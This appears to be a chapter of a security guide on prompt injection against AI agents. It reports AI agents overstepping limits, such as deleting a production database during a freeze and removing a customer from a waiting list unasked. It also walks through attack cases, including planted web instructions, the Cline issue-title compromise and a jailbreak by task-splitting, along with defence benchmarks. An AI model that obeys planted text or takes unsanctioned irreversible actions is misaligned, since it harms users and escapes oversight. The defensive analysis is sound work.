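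Researchers have kept finding such flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days that July, with targets that included Claude's browser extension. The Hacker News reported another set of flaws, CoSnitch, in the consumer version of Copilot. The researchers who found CoSnitch repeatedly asked Copilot why a prompt couldn't run without the user doing anything, and its answers revealed an undocumented setting in web addresses that became part of the attack. They told Microsoft in December 2025, but users remained vulnerable until the patches arrived in August 2026. The researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

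### Instructions planted on the web

The public web is the easiest place to count attempts because anyone can search it. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google first searched for phrases typical of injections. Most pages with these phrases are articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage belonged to the page around it, and had people check the remaining passages.

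Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like site owners' experiments or jokes. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

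Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't say how many there were, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, which is where the office assistant would read most of its untrusted text.

In the same week the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes examples from live sites. Sewani found them by flagging pages with certain phrases, such as ones that address a language model directly. One example gave payment agents step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a command to delete what may have been a backup folder. Others seem less serious than Sewani suggests. One passage, which he calls a sophisticated denial-of-service attack, forbids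 AI systems to answer questions about the page and asks for a poem about corn instead. Another page asks for a secret key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in hacking contests, so it may be a puzzle.

Sewani offers no evidence that an agent obeyed any of the ten examples, and his post ends by explaining how Forcepoint's product blocks them. He chose the examples to illustrate techniques, so they can't be used to judge how common each kind of attack is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint suspected organised tooling because the same wording appeared on several sites.

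An academic count makes that inference look weak. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Results from two further search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts. Another, which tells the model to send its user to a different site, appeared 1,262 times on a single host. Wording can spread without a shared toolkit, because one site repeats it on every page or because people copy a joke.

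Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. More than half tried to make the model produce garbage. Thousands were defensive, such as notices forbidding reuse of personal details or trick questions to catch bots that fill in forms.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 of them, presented the page containing each one in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarize it. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and commercial closed models in 0.6%. Models followed it in 3.9% of runs when the software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden, and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code. Part of that difference arose because some pages were too long for the model to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

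A low rate for summaries doesn't imply a low rate for an agent that can spend money. The counts are also biased toward crude attacks because all three searches began with known phrases. The searches would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a message to a colleague. A site can also hide its planted text from the archive's crawler by showing it only to AI agents. The low sophistication that Google reports is therefore partly a result of how it searched.

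Stronger evidence of criminal intent came in July 2026, when the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that were more organised than anything in the April reports. In one, the attacker used a fake software documentation page to tell coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other promoted an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers had raised both sites in search rankings so that agents would find them. SC Media reports that the researchers traced the culprit to a GitHub account with ten repositories linked to similar sites, some of which requested small payments to settle copyright disputes.

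Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it with 26 models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that four paid. In the DeBank test, two models accepted the fake site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. These results help in choosing a model, but they come from a vendor's sandbox and don't show that any customer's agent lost money.

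In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a real scam page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt worked on a reviewer in use, although it writes in its summary that attackers are actively weaponising the technique.

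TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md, a file from which coding agents take standing instructions, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Disguised as engineering notes, it told the agent to install malware and send out login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and that it reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code. It couldn't establish how the file got there but assumes that a compromised website delivered it through the browser. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, so the crude text found in the April surveys may soon stop being typical.

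### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, built on Claude, to sort GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The software copied each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

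The agent could read the project's code but not change it, and it held no credentials for publishing releases. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache of saved files, and the job that published Cline's nightly test version used the same cache as the agent. As Willison explained in March 2026, an instruction in an issue could make the agent plant altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and expose its publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's main releases.

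The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026 (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He wrote again three times over the next five weeks, got no substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

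On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version of the command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. One machine can download a package more than once, so the headline may overstate the number of machines affected. Cline compared the altered package with the previous release, found no other change, and reported no theft of user data. The harm was limited because the intruder chose to add a legitimate program, but they could have used the same token to deliver malware.

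The evidence that a planted instruction let the intruder in is strong but circumstantial. Khan noticed that odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February matched the traces of his own public tool for attacking caches. He thought the agent that reads issues was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't be certain. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened it on 28 January. The issue's title contained an instruction copied from tests Khan had run in a public copy of the project. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and retitled it as a user error.

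Bargury concludes with high confidence that this person stole the credentials and published the altered package. The same account had also probed a test repository where another company invited researchers to look for flaws, so he thinks its owner was probably a bug-bounty hunter giving a demonstration. The software added to the package was harmless, which fits that explanation. The attack still did damage, because thousands of downloads included software that Cline had not approved, and Cline lost control of its release credentials.

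The danger lay in another program that trusted files the agent could alter, so a list of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed it. If the office assistant saves its summaries to a shared folder and an automated job later acts on them, an attacker who controls the summaries may also gain the job's privileges.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The attackers in a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 were the agent's users, unlike the Cline attacker, who had to get text in front of someone else's agent. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

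The operators got past Claude's training by dividing the work into small tasks and using the cover story that a security firm was running defensive tests. The story was plausible because real firms probe their clients' networks with the same scans and code.

Anthropic reported that the agent then did 80–90% of the work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The agent also hindered its operators by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

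Anthropic could see what the operators typed, so its account of the deception is credible. The 80–90% figure is harder to assess because it is the company's own estimate, and its report left out the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its claims. Anthropic also sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more of it.

This is the main public case in which users jailbroke an agent and harmed others with it. The victims were not running the agent, so improving their own AI applications would not have stopped those users from misusing Claude.

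### Why the Binance theft doesn't count yet

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking one of the exchange's own AI tools. The theft might be called the first catastrophic jailbreak of an agent.

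According to what is publicly known, the intruders abused the tool from a computer they had already compromised, and nobody has reported an injected instruction. Someone who controls an employee's computer can give the tool orders with the employee's authority, without needing any text to trick it. Thieves have long used stolen access to payment systems in the same way. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that November that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

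The theft would be reclassified as prompt injection if investigators found that the tool had read and acted on an outsider's text, or as a jailbreak if they found that the intruders had persuaded it to do something its rules forbade. The distinction affects what a defender should do next, because protection against planted text would not have stopped someone who was already giving orders from an employee's computer.

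## Deciding what the agent may read and do

Nobody can rely on a model to ignore a stranger's instructions, so a team securing an application should first work out what an attacker could achieve with them. The team should list where untrusted text enters the application, what private data the model can read, and which actions can do damage or send data out.

### An exposure inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three useful terms. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, do or send to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible when all the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst thing it can finish before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

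For the office assistant, with the saved notes and the free room-booking tool from the earlier examples, the inventory might look like this:

| Part of the assistant | Who can put text in it | Private data it exposes to the model | Harm it can do, or way out for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone who knows her address | All her mail | Deletes or moves mail, if the connection allows it |
| File search | Anyone whose document a colleague has saved | Every file she can open | None by itself |
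| Sending mail | Nobody | None | Sends anything in the context to any address, in her name |
| Answer window | Nobody | None | Images and links can carry data out; a false answer can mislead her |
| Saved notes | Anyone whose email led to a note | Contacts, habits, past requests | A false note can redirect later work |
| Room-booking tool | Its publisher | Whatever the model enters in a booking | Cancels bookings; sends details to the publisher |

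The answer window is easy to forget because it isn't a tool, but in EchoLeak the data left through it. The worst an attack could do here is email her most sensitive file to a stranger, since no step between the supplier's paragraph and the mail server requires a separate decision.

The team should fill in the table by inspecting the actual tools and credentials, which may allow more than the developer intended. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a developer who needs an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. In another example, developers try out an extension and replace it, but the agent can still call the old one. The Cline compromise shows that the team should also check for other programs that use what the agent writes without checking it.

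### Dangerous combinations

Most rows in the table are tolerable alone. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant has all three. If the company removes any one, the attack on the price list fails, because the agent can't read the supplier's paragraph, can't read the price list, or can't send the list out.

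Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest of these to remove without making the agent much less useful, but finding every route is difficult. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several that vendors missed. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening one sent data to whoever ran the host. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could reach only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, so researchers had the agent upload the user's files there with a key to the attacker's account.

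The trifecta covers only theft, and an attacker can destroy files without reading them or sending them anywhere. Even if the company removes the mail-sending tool and blocks outside images and links, a supplier's email could still get the assistant to delete messages or cancel a booking. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026), reporting on a white paper by the vendor Noma Security, mentions an attack of this kind on Amazon Q, a coding extension. Someone used a GitHub pull request, a proposed change to the code, to order the extension to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

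Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include such damage. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes actions such as deleting a file, moving a meeting or paying a bill. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a job needs all three properties in one session, a person has to supervise it, or some other reliable check has to be in place.

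Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and the same options apply to the office assistant. The company could remove [A] by accepting mail only from trusted senders, but the assistant would then miss suppliers' emails. The filter would also have to check who wrote the text, because a colleague can forward a supplier's email. Removing [B] makes little sense for an assistant whose job is to handle private mail. That leaves restricting [C], either by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session if the change can't be reversed. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

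Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, but objected that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of [A] and [C] as "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also relabelled the pairings "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on what the team counts as sensitive. For example, a team that doesn't count the employee's calendar as a sensitive system will allow an agent that reads strangers' emails to change it.

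Tracing paths from sources to sinks, as OpenAI does, avoids that problem. The team takes each place where outsiders' text enters (a source), follows it to each harmful action (a sink), and asks what would stop an attack along the way. For the office assistant, one path runs from a supplier's email to a deleted message, another from the room-booking tool's description to outgoing mail, and another from a saved note to the address on a reply. This takes longer than counting properties, and the team still has to decide which paths to accept. It also misses any sink that nobody has listed.

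### The privileges of whoever wrote the text

The strictest rule is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The supplier can't search the company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while the supplier's email is in its context. The rule came out of a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C quotes it approvingly in his NCSC post.

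The privilege rule, which limits an agent to what the person asking could do themselves, directly addresses the confused deputy problem and also stops some insiders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Checking for the trifecta would miss this attack because no data leaves the company. Under the privilege rule, the agent would have refused because the employee couldn't have deleted the logs herself. But the rule wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing contracts to a competitor at the request of an employee who is allowed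 to open them.

Taken literally, the restriction would also prevent much of the assistant's work. If a morning's email came from a dozen people, the assistant would keep only the privileges they all share, which amount to little more than the ability to write to the employee. It couldn't look up a contract to answer a client's question, because the client can't open the company's files. The restriction would also have to continue after the session, because a note based on a stranger's email is still partly the stranger's text.

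### Where the rules disagree

One version of the assistant reads everyone's mail, searches the files and writes only to colleagues, with outside images and links blocked. It passes the trifecta test because nothing can leave the company. It also passes the Rule of Two, provided the team counts colleagues as trusted recipients, which Meta's example would allow. But source and sink analysis shows that a supplier's email could lead to a message in the employee's name, perhaps one asking the accounts department to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The privilege rule forbids the design because the supplier can neither search the files nor write as the employee. The two stricter tests seem right in this case, because an accounts clerk would trust a request from a colleague.

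Even an assistant whose only tool is the inbox could put the false bank details in its summary, and the employee might then make the payment herself. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. The agency attributes the incident to the way agents find shortcuts to a goal. Noma's white paper includes a more serious example, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes.

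The trifecta is still worth learning because anyone can apply it in a minute and it catches the most common kind of publicly reported attack. If a system can pay, delete or publish, the team should also trace the paths and aim to meet the privilege rule for the most dangerous tools.

### Least privilege and what it costs

Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Applying it shortens the list of what an agent may read and do. OWASP calls the absence of least privilege "excessive agency" and divides it into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the top risks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners think the threat has grown considerably.

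OWASP illustrates excess functionality, permission and autonomy with a personal assistant that only needs to summarise mail but uses an extension that can also send it. The developer can remove the excess functionality by switching to a read-only extension, the excess permission by connecting to the mail service with a read-only credential, and the excess autonomy by having the user press "send" on every draft. The read-only credential is the strongest of these defences because the mail server rejects any attempt to send, whatever the model writes and whatever bugs the extension has.

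Some extensions open a document store through one account that can read every user's files. They should instead use the permissions of the person making the request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against letting an email assistant write to any inbox. It also warns against checking permissions only when the agent starts, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one resource, and advises keeping them out of the model's context.

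Limiting the office assistant to the employee's own access is not enough, because EchoLeak took only data that the employee could open. To answer a question about deliveries, the assistant might need only one folder. Even narrow permissions can fail to account for an action's purpose. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

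Splitting the work between agents helps when a single agent would otherwise need every row of the table. One agent could summarise the overnight mail without being able to open files or send anything. Another could answer a client, but only after the employee picks the message and the contract, and it could write only to that client. The second agent would still read the client's text, but that text could expose only one contract, to a client who presumably already has a copy. However, if the first agent passes its summary to the second automatically, the supplier's instruction may be passed on too. Enforcing limits on what agents pass to each other can reduce this risk.

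These restrictions make the assistant less useful to the employee, who can no longer ask it to handle whatever the suppliers need while she goes to a meeting. OpenAI made a similar trade in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits the outbound requests that an attacker could use to steal data. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode isn't meant for everyone, but that losing some functionality is worthwhile for people at elevated risk. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't fit some popular uses well, such as agents working in the background, because stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. OpenAI also warns that if controls make legitimate work difficult, people will move to tools with less oversight. For example, an employee might paste contracts into her personal chatbot account, which the inventory doesn't cover.

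Better models may weaken the case for restricting agents this way. In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Code in a mode where automated checks replace most of the user's approvals. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. An Anthropic engineer suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such mode could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious package, and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to anything harmful. That seems the better approach for now. The result is good news for anyone using those models in Claude Code, but the tests covered a fixed set of scenarios, and a read-only credential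 still limits what an agent can do under a new kind of attack.

### Tools and skills from strangers

A tool's publisher can pass text to the agent through the tool's description and its results. A skill gives its author more influence, because it is a set of written instructions that the agent loads into its context and is meant to follow to do a job. Tools and skills both belong in the inventory as untrusted text until somebody has reviewed them.

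The vendor OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the tool servers it flagged as suspicious and in 26% of the flagged skills. Code that runs as soon as a component is installed or loaded, a more traditional sign of malware, appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. About 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out.

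These are shares of the items OX flagged, so they don't mean that one tool server in five is hostile. If OX had flagged 1% of all servers, about one server in 450 would contain injection or poisoning; if it had flagged 20%, about one in 23 would. OX also sells security products and chose what to flag. The figures are better evidence about where to look for attacks. A scanner that checks only for malicious code would miss many of the bad skills, because the harmful part is written in plain English.

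Marketplaces for such servers may not check them for customers. OX Security reports that 9 of 11 accepted a malicious server without review. OX suggests that a buyer ask who controls a tool, whether anyone can verify the code it runs, and whether the buyer would find out if that code changed. The last question is hard to answer for a tool that runs on the publisher's machines. It also matters for tools that run locally, because an agent set to use the latest version of a server fetches any new release each time it loads, according to Help Net Security. Skills are usually fixed files that someone has to update by hand, so a reviewer has a better chance of checking changes.

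OpenAI recommends keeping a register of approved tools, each with an owner and an expected effect, and blocking any new action that an update adds until the owner has reviewed it. It prefers skills that the organisation wrote itself to downloads of unknown origin. It also recommends reviewing tools in combination, because a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends messages may each pass review on their own. Some tool servers combine these abilities. Noma found that half of those able to communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. For the office assistant, a free room-booking tool from an unknown publisher adds a stranger's text to every session, which is a large risk to take for the convenience of not filling in a form.

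### Jobs to turn down

Official guidance has since become firmer than David C's advice that some jobs may not suit a language model. In the Australian Signals Directorate document, the NCSC and its partner agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's own advice to start small and plan for failure. In August 2026, the NCSC added interim advice after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had sanctioned. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC told firms to assess how much autonomy a system needs before deploying it.

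On a strict reading, the office assistant fails because an employee's mail is sensitive. But many companies already run such assistants, so it is more useful to judge each job separately than the whole product. Summarising mail is defensible if the assistant has read-only access, can't load outside images or links, and can't send messages. Drafting replies for the employee to check is less clearly defensible, because its safety depends on how carefully she reads them. A company that can't risk losing its contracts should reject an assistant that searches all its files and answers strangers without supervision.

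## Measuring how easily an agent is hijacked

Developers publish figures for how often planted text hijacks an agent, but the figures for a single model can vary widely. During 2026, Anthropic reported that attempts to hijack its model Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in one test, 2.68% in another and 90.93% in a third. All three figures can be right, because the attacks were different. A success rate means little without knowing who was attacking and how many tries they had.

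### What a test records

A team can test a copy of the assistant that has an invented inbox, invented files and no connection to the real mail server. The team gives the copy an ordinary job, such as summarising the morning's mail, and plants text somewhere an outsider could write, telling the assistant to do something else, such as send the price list to an outside address. Afterwards a program checks the copy's outbox for that message. The copy needs the same tool descriptions, filters and approval steps as the real assistant, because testing the model without them doesn't measure how easily the assistant employees use can be hijacked.

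The attack success rate comes in two forms. Suppose the team has $n$ scenarios, each pairing a job with an attacker's goal, and makes $k$ attempts in each. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ in scenario $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{rate per attempt} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{rate within } k \text{ attempts} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, x_{ij}$$

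The rate per attempt is how often one hostile email works. The rate within $k$ attempts is how often an attacker who keeps trying gets in at least once. The second rate can be much higher, so people can truthfully quote very different figures for the same test. In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). In one of its coding tests, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%).

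The team also has to measure utility, the share of legitimate jobs the assistant completes. A defence that deleted every incoming email would cut the attack success rate to zero, and only the utility figure would show that the assistant had become useless. The team has to measure utility both with and without an attack under way, because a hostile email can fail to achieve the attacker's goal but still make the assistant give up before it finishes the employee's summary. The attack success rate doesn't count that failure.

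### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, the test set that Choi and colleagues later extended with forged data. The agent's tool calls change simulated accounts, and a program then checks the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal, or both. The first release combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases.

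The weak point is that every defence faces the same fixed attack text, so a filter can score well just by recognising the wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps AgentDojo's tasks but gives the attacker a language model that rewrites failed injections. The attacker gets six rounds per goal and, after each one, learns only in how many cases the injection worked. The attacker has no access to the agent's model and doesn't know which defence is running. A criminal who plants a fake hotel review and watches for payments to arrive is in roughly the same position.

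On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the rewritten ones succeeded. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a useless defence would have appeared to work. Against some of the weaker defences, the original attacks succeeded more often than the rewritten ones, partly because Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the ones they started with. A tester should therefore run both kinds and use the higher success rate.

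The defences that looked strongest also tended to reduce the agent's utility the most. PIGuard and a similar filter from the company Protect AI cut utility by a quarter to a half on every model even when there was no attack, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. CaMeL, which controls where outside data can flow, was the most effective defence overall and reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

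Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request was open-ended. With no defence, the fixed attack hijacked the GPT-4o-mini agent in 87.5% of cases where the user had told it to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. For the two more specific kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. The difference remained with PIGuard, which the rewritten attacks got past 54.2% of the time on open-ended requests and 17.3% of the time on fully specified ones. The employee in the earlier example made an open-ended request when she asked the assistant to deal with anything the suppliers needed. A team that tests the assistant only with precise instructions will underestimate how easily it can be hijacked.

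### Attacks that corrupt the job in hand

In AgentDojo, the attacker usually wants the agent to do an extra task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) introduces 90 cases in which the attacker instead spoils the task already under way. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer presents evidence for $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, it makes the kind of tool call the task requires, but with the wrong amount.

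For each harmful outcome, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of argument. For example, an outright request asks for the larger refund, a false rule misquotes the refund policy, and a false statement about the current situation claims that the authorised total is already $1,074.99. Across five models with no defence, 17.0% of all attacks succeeded, including 15.0% of outright requests and 21.2% of false rules, the most successful kind. A defence that detects and removes suspected injections cut the success rate of outright requests to 2.4%, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A test that used only outright requests would have missed this weakness.

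The results for Progent, which enforces a policy on which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, show how much the choice of attack matters. In the AutoDojo tests, attacks against it succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of request, and it lowered utility by at most 7 points. In the Amazon tests, it barely reduced attack success, from 17.0% to 15.4%, while the share of ordinary jobs completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. I think these results are consistent, because a policy can block tools the job doesn't need, but a tampered refund goes through a tool the job requires.

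CaMeL let through only 1.3% of the tampering attacks, but its agents finished just 13.3% of ordinary jobs. Zhang and colleagues wrote its policies themselves, so a team that spent longer on them might get agents to finish more jobs. Every attack case pairs the planted text with a job that depends on the disputed fact, which an outsider can't normally arrange. The 17.0% attack rate therefore applies only when the two coincide, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

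### Testing for malicious users

In all these tests, the user is honest. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents respond to malicious users. It contains 110 openly harmful tasks, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, for agents with simulated tools. It scores refusal separately from competence, because a jailbreak achieves little if it leaves the model too incoherent to finish a multi-step task.

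AgentHarm presents each harmful job in a single request. The agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused most such jobs but carried out many of them when the requests came in pieces, so a good refusal score doesn't show that an agent will refuse a job that has been split up. Continuing an attack over several turns can also make it more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of its baseline attempts and 78.5% of its multi-turn attempts. A team testing the office assistant would have to write its own harmful jobs, because "show me the salary file" is harmful only in a company that has forbidden it.

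### When attackers adapt to the defence

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of an AgentDojo agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Specialists from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

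Two studies later that year applied the same kind of testing to defences added to a model, rather than to the model itself. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) broke all eight defences it tested. In October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the twelve had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

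| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
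| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspected attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a second model from a secret task | Every case tried |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model, and the other defences are meant to stop injections. The researchers kept each defence's original type of test where they could, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Instead, each defence's new score should be compared with its old one. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also held those attacks to success rates as low as 1% when Nasr and colleagues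 ran them. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, even against some attacks that adapted to it.

The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. They compared people with an automated search on a smaller set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the people between them succeeded in all of them, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The researchers checked every success by hand because the models commonly used to grade such tests can also be fooled.

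How alarming this is depends on the computing power and information an attacker is likely to have. The study allowed heavy computing and, in some tests, gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after every try. Ma and colleagues consider it a valuable worst case, but object that the results are hard to reproduce because people often helped with the attacks. Their own attacker, with six rounds and far less information, got past PIGuard 28.0% of the time, compared with 71% in the earlier study, though on a different underlying model. The study's assumptions seem about right for a filter that anyone can download and practise on. They give the attacker more than most would have when the defence runs only on a company's servers and the company notices repeated failures.

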